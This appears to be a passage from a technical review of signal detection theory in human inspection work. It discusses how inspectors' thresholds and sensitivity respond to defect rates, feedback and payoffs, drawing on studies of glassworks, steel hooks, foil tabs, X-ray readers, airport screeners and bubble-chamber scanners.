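In a factory, the defect rate may change while an inspector is working. Embrey's experiment 5 imitated this with the same equipment. The light appeared on 50 percent of the first 200 trials and on 20 percent of the remaining 300, so the best beta rose from 1 to 4. In one session the students received feedback, and Embrey told them that the rate would be the same as in practice. In the other two, one with feedback and one without, Embrey warned them that the rate would change at some point.

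Log beta did not change significantly between blocks in the session without a warning. It rose significantly in both sessions with a warning, whether or not the students received feedback. Even without a warning, students could have worked out the change from their printouts, because hits and misses add up to the number of signals, which fell from 50 in the second block to 20 in the third. However, the first printout showing the drop came after the third block, so they had only 200 trials left to respond to it.

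After a warning, students who had feedback raised the threshold to a moderately high level and kept it fairly stable. Those without feedback kept raising it until the end of the session. Embrey suggested that a person with a stricter threshold reports fewer signals, takes this to mean that signals have become rarer still, and raises the threshold again. Inspectors who judge the defect rate by how many items they reject could do the same.

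The session without a warning always came first. Afterwards Embrey told any student who had not noticed the change that it had happened. All three students had been through a fall in the rate before the warned sessions and probably knew which way to adjust, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the warning from that of this experience.

Sensitivity seemed to change in this experiment when measured by d′ and two other indices. The area under the ROC curve and a version of d′ corrected for unequal variances showed no significant change. The defective curve was wider than the good one for most of the fitted data, and in that case ordinary d′ can shift when only the threshold moves. Embrey therefore treated the apparent change as an artefact, which is the most reasonable reading. An analyst who had calculated only d′ would have reported a change in the students' ability to see the light.

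### Sluggish beta

Embrey's students moved their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough, a pattern researchers call "sluggish beta". An inspector who is "conservative" in this sense and is used to a defect rate of 50 percent will reject too readily on a line with 10 percent, and one who moves the other way will be too reluctant to reject.

*Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?* (1998) tested five models of how people set the threshold, all of which assume that the inspector optimises something. Ten people examined numbers printed on computer-generated pictures of integrated-circuit chips and accepted or rejected each chip. The experimenters varied both the defect rate and the payoffs. The best-fitting model was a form of expected utility, in which people weigh outcomes by their personal value, modified to account for sluggish beta.

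This result supports the general form of the threshold formula but corrects how far it predicts the threshold will move. The modified model tended to suit participants whom the Matching Familiar Figures Test classified as accurate, but it was not the best description of everyone. In that test, people look for the one drawing among several near-copies that exactly matches an original. The link suggests that individual habits of comparison affect how people set the threshold, but with ten participants it is only a rough indication.

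A simple measure of sluggishness is the fraction of the ideal change in ln(beta) that an inspector makes. It is similar to the lability in Sylla and Drury's model. Embrey's averages give fractions of 0.55 with feedback and 0.21 without. The next table applies these fractions to an inspector with a d′ of 2 who starts with an unbiased threshold. The inspector then receives 1,000 items, 100 of them defective, and the two kinds of error have equal costs.

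| Share of the ideal change made | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 15.9% | 159 |
| 21% | 78% | 10.9% | 120 |
| 55% | 66% | 5.5% | 84 |
| All | 46% | 1.8% | 70 |

An inspector who makes 55 percent of the ideal change avoids 75 of the 89 mistakes that a full change would avoid, so this degree of sluggishness causes few extra mistakes here. An inspector who makes only 21 percent of the change avoids fewer than half of those 89 mistakes, and for a firm with thousands of items a day that could justify the cost of providing feedback.

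The degree of sluggishness also matters for models that assume a conservative inspector, such as the one in *Pairing human and machine-vision in industrial inspection tasks*. The fractions from Embrey's data should not be used as standard values in such models, because they come from three students judging the brightness of a disc.

These experiments do not establish why beta is sluggish. People may underestimate how much the defect rate has changed, or they may estimate it well but fail to act on the estimate. Studies in the 1960s by Edwards, Phillips and others found that people generally revise their probability estimates less than Bayes' rule requires, which favours the first explanation. The flatness of the payoff curve near its peak favours the second. Embrey proposed separating the two by asking people how likely the next item was to be defective and measuring their thresholds in the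 same experiment.

### Payoffs and instructions

Payoffs are harder to manipulate than defect rates, because an experimenter can announce a scale of rewards but cannot be sure that anyone adopts it. In *The Effects of Multitasking on Quality Inspection in Advanced Manufacturing Systems*, Pesante, Williges and Woldstad (2001) cite experiments by Williges (1971, 1973) and by Williges and North (1972) as part of the evidence that payoffs, feedback and the ratio of signals to non-signals all affect inspection decisions. Their own experiment varied neither the payoffs nor the defect rate, but it shows that an instruction about payoffs can have little effect.

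Twelve students inspected pictures of white plates for specks and scratches while doing up to four other tasks, such as scheduling orders and counting stock. Each session had 500 plates, of which 200 had a blemish over the size limit, 250 had a blemish under it and 50 had none. The experimenters sized the blemishes for each student to be just noticeably larger or smaller than the limit. They asked the students to treat the payoffs as neutral and gave no immediate feedback.

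The students were good at the task, with a mean d′ of 3.10, but they were too reluctant to reject. Their mean c was 0.66 and their mean beta was 19.06, compared with an ideal beta of 1.25. The mean beta probably overstates their reluctance, since a few very cautious people can raise an average of ratios. The mean c and d′ together correspond to a beta of about 8, still far above the ideal, and imply a hit rate of about 81 percent and a false-alarm rate of about 1 percent. The ideal threshold would have raised the hit rate to 93 percent and the false-alarm rate to about 5 percent.

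Pesante and colleagues suggest that instructions alone do not control the payoffs people adopt. That seems right, although the experiment had no comparison group with real rewards or different instructions. Sluggish beta does not obviously explain the result, because the ideal threshold was close to neutral and the students set theirs well above it. They may have felt that rejecting a good plate was worse than passing a bad one, regardless of the instructions.

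The threshold also varied with the mix of work. Students doing one or three tasks were less reluctant to reject when both kinds of blemish could appear on the same plate than when only one kind appeared. Students doing five tasks were more reluctant. The defect rate and stated payoffs had not changed, and d′ stayed constant, so other features of a job can evidently move the threshold too.

Real rewards may work better than instructions. In 1959, Siegel and Goldstein studied a simpler task, in which people predicted which of two events would happen next. Always choosing the more common event is the best way to get the most predictions right, but without rewards people tend to predict each event about as often as it occurs. As the experimenters raised the rewards for correct predictions and the penalties for wrong ones, people chose the more common event more often. But they saw the outcome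 after every prediction, whereas an inspector seldom learns whether a decision was right.

### When the threshold moves

Zunzanyika and Drury tested the role of information more directly in 1975. Inspectors sorted items from batches with 10, 20 or 30 percent defects into four boxes, from "definitely accept" to "definitely reject". Some were told in advance what type of defect to expect, some were told afterwards how they had done, and some were told both. A control group inspected the same batches without either kind of information.

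Among the informed inspectors, beta rose linearly with the ratio of good to defective items, as the threshold formula predicts, but the control group's results did not fit a straight line. This agrees with Embrey's finding that people adjust better when they get feedback from a source other than the items themselves. However, the differences between the kinds of information were no greater than the control group's improvement from practice alone.

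Zunzanyika and Drury also found an exception to the usual pattern, because both sensitivity and the threshold changed significantly with the defect rate. The result may be an artefact of unequal variances, as in Embrey's experiment 5, or sensitivity may really have changed. The boundaries between the four boxes gave three estimates of d′ at different thresholds. A large difference in variance would have made these estimates differ, but they did not differ significantly, which counts against an artefact. Embrey thought the results too ambiguous for a definite conclusion, partly because Zunzanyika and Drury had not drawn an ROC curve.

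People can sometimes learn the defect rate from the items alone. For a 1972 master's thesis, Sims asked people to inspect printed pictures of circuit boards and to predict before each one whether it would be defective. The defect rate was 2, 14 or 26 percent. Within 30 items, the predictions differed significantly between the three rates, though they were less extreme than the true rates. Telling people the rate in advance did not make their estimates more accurate. By the end, the estimates followed the share of boards that people had classified as defective more closely than the share that were actually defective.

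In a second experiment, Sims told two people to expect 2 percent defects and then raised the rate to 14 percent halfway through. One adjusted their estimate of the rate accurately within 60 items, and the other's estimate did not change significantly. Sims did not report hits or false alarms, so neither experiment shows whether people moved their thresholds when their estimates changed.

Embrey attributed the difference between these findings and those of the light experiments to task difficulty. The faults on Sims's boards seem to have been much easier to see than the faint light. Inspectors who can recognise most defects can judge the defect rate fairly accurately from their own decisions. When defects are hard to recognise, inspectors' counts include false alarms and leave out misses. Inspectors therefore need a warning or feedback most on difficult items, where a badly placed threshold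 also does more damage.

In Embrey's later training experiments, people adjusted best to changing defect rates after training at one fixed rate, with cues before the items, feedback after them and information about their score. Embrey proposed that they had learned the fixed rate well enough to use it as a reference point for judging whether other rates were higher or lower.

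## Evidence from inspectors at work

Unlike laboratory experimenters, factory managers usually don't know which items are defective. Their records show how many items the inspectors accepted and rejected, but not which decisions were right. Someone has to check the items again to find out, and most firms can afford to re-check only a sample.

### Both rates from re-checked samples

Drury and Addison (1973), in *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density*, estimated hit and false-alarm rates from records of this kind. Their method, as Embrey describes it, needs three figures. A is the share of all items that the inspectors accept, x is the share of rejected items that prove good on re-checking, and y is the share of accepted items that prove defective.

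Accepted defective items make up A × y of the total, and rejected defective items make up (1 − A) × (1 − x). Together they give the defect rate, and the other two rates follow:

defect rate = A × y + (1 − A) × (1 − x)

hit rate = (1 − A) × (1 − x) / defect rate

false-alarm rate = (1 − A) × x / (1 − defect rate)

Suppose the inspectors accept 90 percent of items, 20 percent of the rejects are good, and 2 percent of the accepted items are defective. Of 1,000 items, the inspectors reject 100, of which 80 are defective and 20 are good, and accept 900, of which 18 are defective and 882 are good. That makes 98 defective items and 902 good ones, a defect rate of 9.8 percent. The hit rate is 80/98, or 0.82, and the false-alarm rate is 20/902, or 0.022. These rates give a d′ of about 2.9, a c of about 0.55 and a beta of about 5.

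The positive c shows that the inspectors are already reluctant to reject items. A fifth of the rejects were good mainly because so many of the items inspected were good. A manager who saw only that fraction might wrongly tell the inspectors to reject fewer items.

The estimates depend heavily on y, which is usually a small percentage estimated from a limited sample. If the firm re-checks 200 accepted items, it should find four defective ones on average, but it will find two or fewer, or six or more, in about 45 percent of such samples. Finding two would raise the estimated d′ to 3.3, and finding six would lower it to 2.7. A single week's figures are therefore weak evidence of whether inspectors have improved.

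### A glassworks that speeded up its feedback

Drury and Addison studied a glassworks where inspectors examined every product because the products were expensive. Embrey identifies them as colour television tubes. Special examiners re-checked samples of the accepted and rejected tubes. After 12 weeks the factory moved these examiners to just after the main inspection, and the inspectors received the results much sooner. The records cover ten months, and Embrey describes weekly figures for the 12 weeks up to and including the change and the 11 weeks after it.

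With faster feedback, the percentage of faults that the inspectors missed fell by half. Drury and Addison found that d′ also rose significantly, so the inspectors had become more sensitive to faults and had not just moved along the same ROC curve. In the laboratory, by contrast, feedback had mainly helped people to place the threshold. A lower threshold alone could also have halved the misses, but it would have led inspectors to reject more good items. In the example above, an inspector who cut the misses from 18 to 9 this way would reject 51 good items per 1,000 instead of 20.

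Embrey could not see why d′ rose, unless the special examiners had taught the inspectors something about the critical defects, which is a reasonable guess. The examiners' verdicts also served as the standard of truth, so d′ in this study measures how well the inspectors agreed with the examiners. An inspector who learned what the examiners counted as a fault would score a higher d′ without seeing the glass any better. The factory would still benefit if the examiners had the right standard.

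The study had no comparison group without faster feedback, so anything else that changed at the glassworks around the twelfth week could have contributed to the result. Drury and Addison also analysed the inspectors as a group. Embrey objected that this hides differences between individuals, and that a few inspectors with low sensitivity and badly placed thresholds could be lowering the performance of the whole system.

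Pooling can even create an apparent change in d′. Suppose two inspectors each have a d′ of 3, but one has a c of 0.75 and the other a c of −0.75. Their combined hit rate is 88 percent and their combined false-alarm rate 12 percent, which gives a d′ of only 2.4. If feedback then brought both of them to a c of 0, the pooled d′ would rise to 3 and the miss rate would fall from 12 to 7 percent, though neither inspector had become any better at telling good tubes from faulty ones. These two thresholds are very far apart, and a smaller gap would have a smaller effect. Individual records would have shown whether pooling caused the change in d′.

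Embrey also objected to how Drury and Addison tested the equal-variance model. They converted the weekly rates to z-scores and fitted one straight line to the weeks before the change and another to the weeks after. Neither slope differed significantly from 1, the value expected if the variances are equal. They fitted the lines by least squares, which assumes that only the hit rate contains error, although both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate came from samples. Embrey preferred maximum-likelihood methods, which allow for error in both, but thought the complaint perhaps "unnecessarily purist" because the correlations were very high, at 0.803 and 0.802.

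Those correlations are less reassuring than Embrey suggests. If least squares gives a slope of 1 and the correlation is 0.8, assuming instead that all the error is in the false-alarm rate would give a slope of about 1.55. The true slope could lie anywhere between the two. The glassworks data are compatible with equal variances but do not rule out a sizeable difference.

### Following the defect rate or protecting the outgoing product

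The inspectors caught a smaller share of the faults when the incoming glass was better, as people did in most of the laboratory studies. Under the threshold formula, beta should be proportional to the number of good items per defective item when payoffs are fixed, so a graph of one against the other should be a straight line through the origin, with a slope that depends on the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Drury and Addison's data fitted such a line after the change but not before it.

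Embrey offers two explanations that keep the threshold formula. Faster results may have given the inspectors a better idea of how many faults were coming through, or fixed their idea of how serious each kind of mistake was.

Sampling error could also explain part of the difference between the two periods. Beta and the defect rate are estimated from the same re-checked samples, so a chance error in a sample affects both. In the example with 98 defective items, finding 3 percent of accepted items defective instead of 1 percent raises the estimate of beta from 3.4 to 6.0, but lowers the estimated number of good items per defective one from 10.2 to 8.3. Errors in x have a similar effect. Chance errors therefore tend to produce a downward line, which makes the upward line after the change more convincing. They could also have hidden any adjustments the inspectors made to their thresholds before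 the change.

Drury and Addison proposed instead that the inspectors were trying to keep the outgoing percentage of defective tubes constant. The factory judged its inspectors partly on this figure, which also affected relations with customers. An inspector could do this without estimating the defect rate, by becoming stricter when the examiners reported too many faulty tubes among the accepted ones and more lenient when they reported few. Embrey thought the data made this hypothesis reasonable too, and noted that it still fits signal detection theory if the inspectors changed their payoffs as the incoming quality changed.

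The next table compares the two accounts for an inspector with a d′ of 2.9. Both start from the earlier example, where beta is 5 and 2 percent of accepted items are defective. In one, the inspector continues to treat a miss as 1.8 times as bad as a false alarm, and in the other, the inspector keeps the defective share of accepted items at 2 percent.

| Defect rate | Fixed costs: beta | Fixed costs: hit rate | Fixed costs: outgoing share defective | Fixed outgoing share: beta | Fixed outgoing share: hit rate |
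|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.4 | 74% | 1.4% | 30 | 61% |
| 9.8% | 5.0 | 82% | 2.0% | 5.0 | 82% |
| 20% | 2.2 | 88% | 3.0% | 1.1 | 92% |

Both inspectors catch a smaller share of defects when defects are rare, so the drop in detection at the glassworks fits either one. A firm could tell them apart by the outgoing share, which more than doubles between the top and bottom rows for the inspector with fixed costs, or by the shape of the graph, since the inspector who protects the outgoing product has to move beta much further than the straight line allows. But the firm would have to re-check about 3,000 accepted items to distinguish reliably between outgoing shares of 1.4 and 2 percent, and the two curves would look similar over a narrow range of defect rates. These difficulties may explain why the glassworks data seemed to support both accounts.

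The halving of missed faults is evidence that the inspectors did not aim for the same share of defective items in the outgoing product throughout the study. If the defect rate stayed the same, that share also fell by about half. Inspectors determined to keep it at 2 percent would have used their better discrimination to reject fewer good tubes, and would have gone on missing about as many faults as before. The inspectors could still have held the share constant within each period, at a lower level after the change.

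A factory could test which account is right by making false alarms more expensive, for instance by charging the inspectors' department for every good tube it scrapped, without changing the outgoing target. Inspectors who weigh costs would raise their thresholds, while those who try to keep the outgoing share on target would not. The factory could also test this without changing incentives, by giving inspectors batches of known quality that vary as widely as those in the table.

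### Hook inspectors, and one with the wrong rule

Two years before the glassworks paper, Sheehan and Drury tested a company's inspectors on steel hooks (*The analysis of industrial inspection*, 1971). The inspectors differed widely in age and eyesight, but the company considered them equally competent. They checked six batches in which 20 percent of the hooks had one defect, and five in which a similar share had two. Because these were prepared batches, nobody had to estimate the hit rate from re-checked samples.

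According to Embrey, all the inspectors used strict thresholds for rejecting hooks. They rejected few good hooks but missed a relatively large number of defective ones, although missed defects were "expensive" in this job. How wrong the thresholds were depends on how much a miss costs compared with a false alarm. At a defect rate of 20 percent, there are four good hooks for each defective one, so inspectors should be somewhat reluctant to reject as long as a miss costs less than four times as much as a false alarm. Embrey calls the inspectors' strategy inappropriate but gives no figure for the cost. Sheehan and Drury discussed rapid feedback as a way to get inspectors to change their strategy, and the glassworks later introduced that kind of feedback.

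Most of the inspectors' results fitted an ROC curve moderately well, but one woman's were far from it. She was rejecting large numbers of acceptable hooks for a surface blemish that she should have ignored. Sheehan and Drury thought that signal detection theory made a mistake like this easier to spot than other measures of inspection did.

Signal detection theory can help identify an inspector who has a problem, but not its cause. Suppose an inspector rejects 84 percent of defective hooks and 2 percent of good ones, giving a d′ of 3.05 and a c of 0.53. One hook in five has a harmless blemish, whether or not it is also defective. If she starts rejecting all the blemished hooks, her hit rate rises to 87 percent and her false-alarm rate to 22 percent, so her d′ falls to 1.9 and her c to −0.17. These measures suggest that she has become less able to detect defects and too ready to reject hooks,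 when she only needs one corrected instruction. Someone would have to examine the hooks she rejected to discover that.

Sheehan and Drury also found that d′ was lower in older inspectors. In a second experiment, they found that it was higher when inspectors knew in advance which type of defect to expect. Embrey was wary of these values because Sheehan and Drury took d′ from tables that assume equal variances, and fitted their curves by eye instead of testing that assumption.

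### Parts for nuclear weapons

A much larger test produced the opposite pattern of errors. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), by See of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes a test in which 82 inspectors from the country's nuclear weapons programme examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85 percent of the defective parts and 35 percent of the acceptable ones, which gives a d′ of 1.42 and a c of −0.33. The inspectors were biased towards rejecting parts, but their hit rate was still not much above the industry average of 80 percent that See cites.

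The parts were small foil tabs used in components that are critical for detonation and safety. The study plan in See (2014), *Visual Inspection Reliability Study*, required participants to have at least a year of routine inspection experience at work and to reach 90 percent accuracy in training before the test. The defects included tears, punctures, creases and badly placed stake marks. Some were a matter of degree, since a fold in the foil was acceptable if it was small enough. In preliminary results, accuracy ranged from roughly 10 to 90 percent depending on the type of defect, so the single d′ of 1.42 averages over some defects that inspectors usually missed and others they usually caught. It also averages over 82 people, and differences between their thresholds would lower it, as in the pooled example above.

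A bias toward rejecting parts may well suit this work. If 5 percent of parts were defective, inspectors with these rates would reject 375 parts in every 1,000, of which about 332 would be good. Their threshold would be optimal at that defect rate if a miss were about 30 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio does not seem excessive for a part that affects whether a nuclear weapon detonates safely. If so, reducing the high scrap rate would require better discrimination between good and defective parts rather than a higher threshold for rejection.

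The foil-tab inspectors were unusual. In *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, Drury and colleagues put typical error rates at 20 to 30 percent and report that misses are much more frequent than false alarms. They add that too little inspection time leads to misses and too much leads to false alarms. The foil-tab inspectors averaged about a minute per tab, a long time for one small piece of foil, and this may have led them to mistake harmless irregularities for defects.

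See tried to improve the results with confidence ratings as well. Each inspector rated how sure he or she was of each decision, and a second inspector rechecked the items the first had judged with low or medium confidence. This looks sensible under signal detection theory, because the least certain decisions should be nearest the threshold, where a second opinion is most likely to correct a mistake. Preliminary results suggested that the second inspection might help, but the final analysis found it neither effective nor efficient.

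One possible reason is that some misses are failures of search, which See and colleagues describe as the part of the task people are least likely to do very well. An inspector who never notices a tiny tear will accept the tab with high confidence, so the tab does not go to the second inspector. The second inspector instead gets the items that are hard to judge, and may find them just as hard.

### Radiologists who disagree

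Doctors who read X-rays do a similar job, and they often disagree about the same picture. According to Embrey, Lusted analysed radiologists' readings in 1971 and concluded that they disagreed because they used different thresholds, not because they differed in ability. Where this is the cause, a hospital can reduce disagreement by setting a shared standard for how certain readers should be before reporting an abnormality, without retraining them to see better.

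Embrey gave Lusted's conclusion more weight than those of most inspection studies because Lusted had plotted ROC curves and used a measure of sensitivity that allows for unequal variances. Lusted did find that paramedical staff had lower sensitivity than radiologists. But Sheft and colleagues reported in 1970 that X-ray technicians with five months' training detected abnormalities as well as senior consultants did.

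Recent data on ultrasound images of the parotid, a salivary gland in front of the ear, show that readers can differ in both sensitivity and bias. In *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, six examiners classified growths as malignant or not. The best had a d′ of 2.52 (95 percent confidence interval 2.01 to 3.27), and the weakest had a d′ of 0.83 (0.39 to 1.34). The two examiners with the lowest d′ were also the only ones with a negative c, meaning they were inclined to call a growth malignant. Agreeing on a threshold would not have made the six equally good. A hospital therefore has to measure its own readers to know whether Lusted's remedy will work.

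### Uncontrolled defects and fallible re-checkers

Nobody controlled the defect rate at the glassworks, so Drury and Addison could plot an ROC curve only because the inspectors' thresholds happened to vary enough. The thresholds, measured by beta, ranged from 1.02 to 5.03. Embrey found this much variation surprising because there had been no large, systematic change in the parts of the task likely to affect the threshold. Changes in customers' standards may have caused it.

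When the defect rate changes in a factory, the type of defect may change with it. A worn machine may produce many faulty items that all have the same obvious scratch. The hit rate would then rise with the defect rate because the defects were easier to see, and an analyst could mistake this for a shift in the threshold. An experimenter avoids the problem by using the same kinds of defect at every rate.

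The re-checkers are also inspectors and make mistakes. Embrey thought the special examiners at the glassworks were probably subject to the same pressures as the people they checked, such as the changing demands of customers. Suppose the re-checkers in the first example have the same hit and false-alarm rates as the inspectors, and their mistakes are independent of the inspectors' mistakes. They would report that 34 percent of the rejects were good and 3.8 percent of the accepted items were defective. The inspectors' estimated d′ would then be 2.2, although its true value is 2.9.

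Shared mistakes distort the estimate in the other direction. If the re-checkers also miss half of the faults the inspectors missed, y falls from 2 to 1 percent and the estimated d′ rises to 3.3. The glassworks moved its examiners closer to the inspectors, which could have made their mistakes more alike if the two groups began to discuss what counted as a fault. Some of the measured rise in d′ could have come from this, and a re-check by people with no contact with either group would have shown how much.

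The method does not work when defects are very rare. See and colleagues mention production systems with defect rates of one in a million, where human detection becomes ineffective. A re-checked sample of accepted items from such a line would almost never contain a miss, so the firm could not estimate a hit rate from it. Prepared batches, such as the steel hooks and the foil tabs, solve this problem because the experimenter can include as many defects as the calculation needs. But inspectors tend to set a different criterion when 20 percent of items are defective than when almost none are, so the criterion measured in the test may not be the one they use at work.

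## Does d-prime stay fixed when only the threshold moves?

Most of the evidence that inspectors keep their sensitivity when defect rates change consists of findings that d′ did not change significantly. These findings are good evidence only if the distributions for good and defective items are equally wide. In the experiment where Embrey changed the defect rate during the session, they mostly were not.

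### Several thresholds from one inspector

Testing the equal-variance assumption requires several pairs of hit and false-alarm rates from the same person, each at a different threshold. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) describes four ways to get them, three of which move the threshold by changing the payoffs, the defect rate or the instructions.

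The fourth uses confidence ratings. An inspector might sort items into "surely good", "probably good", "probably defective" and "surely defective". Counting only the last group as rejections gives the rates for a strict threshold. Adding the "probably defective" items gives the rates for a laxer one, and adding the "probably good" items gives the rates for the laxest. Ratings are quick to collect, but the method assumes that confidence and decisions draw on the same evidence, so that the ratings predict what would happen if the threshold really moved.

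The analyst then plots z(H) against z(F). As before, put the centre of the good curve at 0, give it a standard deviation of 1, and call the threshold t, so that z(F) = −t. The defective curve now has its centre at m and a standard deviation of σ, which makes z(H) equal to (m − t)/σ. Replacing t gives a straight line:

z(H) = m/σ + (1/σ) × z(F)

The slope, s, is 1/σ, the standard deviation of the good curve divided by that of the defective curve. It is 1 if the curves are equally wide and less than 1 if defective items vary more.

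Slopes a little below 1 are common when people detect faint signals. *Stage 2 Registered Report*, a study of how confident people are in what they see, found a median slope of 0.86 in a detection experiment. Slopes also differ between individuals. *Dissociating sensitivity from bias in the Mini Profile of Music Perception Skills* plots a separate curve for each listener, including one who meets the equal-variance assumption and another who clearly violates it.

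### How far d′ drifts, and an index that does not

This table shows an example inspector whose line has a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 2.0. The inspector's ability is the same in every row, and only the threshold moves.

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | c | d′ | A′ | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 68% | 1.06 | 3.03 | 0.917 | 2.43 |
| 2% | 78% | 0.64 | 2.82 | 0.937 | 2.43 |
| 15% | 92% | −0.17 | 2.41 | 0.934 | 2.43 |
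| 30% | 95% | −0.58 | 2.21 | 0.905 | 2.43 |

If this inspector relaxed the threshold and the false-alarm rate rose from 2 to 15 percent, d′ would fall from 2.82 to 2.41, and a manager would probably conclude that the inspector had become worse at seeing defects. When only the threshold moves, d′ changes by 2(1 − s)/(1 + s) times the change in c, where s is the slope. That is half the change in c at a slope of 0.6, and 15 percent of it at a slope of 0.86.

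The last column is an index that allows for the slope:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × (z(H) − s × z(F))

The second bracket is the intercept of the line, which is the same at every threshold. In the 2 percent row, z(H) is 0.768 and z(F) is −2.054, so the bracket is 0.768 + 0.6 × 2.054, or 2.0. The square root, 1.213 here, converts the intercept into the distance between the centres of the curves, measured in units of the root mean square of their standard deviations. When the slope is 1, d_a equals d′.

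Researchers often turn to A′ instead, in the belief that it makes no assumptions about the curves. It estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of rates:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

But many different ROC curves pass through any one point, so a formula that uses one point has to assume the curve's shape. Sterchi and colleagues explain that A′, like d′, implies a symmetrical curve. In the table, A′ is highest near the neutral threshold and falls on both sides, although the true area under this inspector's curve is 0.96 throughout. A′ can mislead even when the variances are equal. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research on long watches, reports a 2021 simulation by McCarley and colleagues in which A′ fell whenever the threshold moved away from neutral in either direction.

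### Airport screeners and X-rayed bags

Sterchi and colleagues tested these indices on professional airport screeners, for whom the "defect" is a prohibited item in a bag. In their first experiment, 31 screeners examined 128 X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a gun, a knife, an improvised bomb or another prohibited item. The screeners knew half of these items from their training system, and the other half were new.

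For half of the images, the screeners decided as they would at a checkpoint. For the rest, the experimenters told them to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. This instruction should lower the threshold for rejecting a bag without making anyone better or worse at recognising weapons. Ten screeners hardly changed how often they rejected bags, so Sterchi and colleagues analysed the other 21.

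| | Known items, usual threshold | Known items, lower threshold | New items, usual threshold | New items, lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| d′ | 2.25 | 2.01 | 1.63 | 1.27 |
| A′ | 0.916 | 0.899 | 0.851 | 0.817 |
| d_a with slope 0.6 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 1.28 | 1.19 |
| Area from confidence ratings | 0.894 | 0.906 | 0.799 | 0.793 |

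Both d′ and A′ fell significantly for both kinds of item, which would normally suggest that the screeners had lost sensitivity. But there was no significant change in d_a or in the area under the curve, which Sterchi and colleagues calculated by joining the points from each screener's confidence ratings.

The screeners also took longer under the second instruction: their average time to pass a harmless bag correctly rose from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds. The extra time could have changed their sensitivity as well as their threshold, but it should have improved sensitivity, and d′ fell. If sensitivity did improve, the true slope was lower than the two thresholds suggest. Eye-tracking of 18 screeners found no significant change in how often they looked at the prohibited item, so the instruction seems to have affected their decisions and not their search.

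The experiment was small for this purpose, with only 16 images behind each screener's hit rate for one kind of item under one instruction. The slope estimates were also very uncertain. For known items, the median was 0.53, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.75. The slope of 0.6 in the table came from earlier baggage experiments, which makes the steadiness of d_a more convincing than if Sterchi and colleagues had chosen the slope to fit their own data.

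The second experiment estimated the slope more precisely. 124 screeners examined 128 images under one set of instructions and rated their confidence in each decision from 1 to 5. With two decisions and five levels of confidence, each person supplied nine pairs of rates. The averaged points lay close to a straight line, and the mean slope for the 122 screeners in the analysis was 0.54 (0.50 to 0.60). Estimates based on confidence ratings and estimates based on instructions rely on different assumptions, so their agreement is good evidence that the slope in this task is well below 1.

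A likely reason is that prohibited items differ greatly in how easy they are to recognise. A pistol seen from the side may produce very strong evidence, while a knife seen end-on may produce hardly any. This variation spreads out the defective curve. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and colleagues, 2019) contrasts these varied and ambiguous targets with a standard laboratory task, in which people look for one perfectly formed letter T among other letters. Using a single kind of target largely removes this source of extra variation.

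However, a slope of 0.5 or 0.6 cannot hold for every inspector. A line with a slope below 1 falls below the chance line at a high enough false-alarm rate, where the inspector would reject good items more often than defective ones. With an intercept of 2.0 and a slope of 0.6, this happens only at a false-alarm rate too close to 100 percent to matter. With an intercept of 0.5 and the same slope, it happens at 89 percent. Sterchi and colleagues therefore expect the slope to approach 1 as sensitivity falls, as psychologists have repeatedly found in studies of recognition memory.

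### Photographs of particle tracks

Embrey had reached a similar conclusion in the 1976 thesis with experienced workers and a different kind of image. A bubble chamber is a tank of liquefied gas in which particles from an accelerator leave visible tracks. At the University of Birmingham, workers called scanners searched photographs of these tracks for "events", collisions from which new tracks branched off. Events took the place of defects, and about one photograph in five contained an event of the type the scanner was looking for.

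Seven scanners with at least a year's experience worked through real film in half-hour sessions. Embrey varied the background noise and whether the scanners were looking for events with two branches or four, and divided each session into three ten-minute periods. This produced 126 pairs of hit and false-alarm rates.

Embrey had expected equal variances because such experienced scanners should know events and ordinary tracks equally well. The 126 points plotted together showed no significant correlation, but they mixed scanners of different ability. Embrey then fitted a separate line for each scanner in each ten-minute period. All 21 sets were consistent with a straight line, and the evidence from events was on average 1.36 times as spread out as the evidence from other photographs, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.73.

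This estimate is weaker than the one for baggage. Embrey had not deliberately moved anyone's threshold, and each line was based on six points from different noise conditions and types of event. False alarms were also very rare, so chance could have produced much of the variation in z(F). Embrey acknowledged that this might have contributed to the apparent difference in variance. The other explanation was that the events varied greatly, with some partly hidden by other tracks or branching off at very narrow angles. Embrey thought the faults at the glassworks, where the slope had been close to 1, varied much less.

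When the variances are unequal, beta needs a correction too. A wider curve is also lower, so the analyst must multiply the usual beta by the slope. The scanners' corrected mean beta fell from 3.36 in the first ten minutes to 2.59 and then 2.20. Embrey suggested that they began cautiously because they felt they were on trial, then returned to their everyday threshold. In their normal work, a more senior scanner checked every event they reported, so a false alarm did little harm.

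Embrey took the final beta as support for the theory because it matched a calculated optimum of 2.2. The match seems to come from an error in Embrey's formula, which subtracts the costs instead of adding them. In a survey, the scanners valued a correct "no event" at 4 and a hit at 10, and put the cost of a false alarm at 1. Events appeared in a fifth of the photographs, so the correct formula gives a best beta of 4 × (4 + 1)/(10 + the cost of a miss), which is at most 2. The scanners were still moving in the right direction, but they remained stricter than their stated values implied.

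Embrey also found a correlation of 0.92 between d′ and A′ and thought it encouraging. The correlation does not show that either index was right, because both assume a symmetrical curve and will tend to agree even when the real curve is lopsided.

The scanners' d′ was about the same for both types of event, but they took longer over events with two branches. Embrey's explanation was that people who set their own pace can make up for a harder task by looking for longer. When inspectors control their own time, interpreting an unchanged d′ therefore also requires knowing how long they looked.

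### What a steady d′ can hide

If the slope is below 1, an inspector who becomes stricter but keeps the same sensitivity should show a higher d′, so a d′ that stays level is a sign of lost sensitivity.

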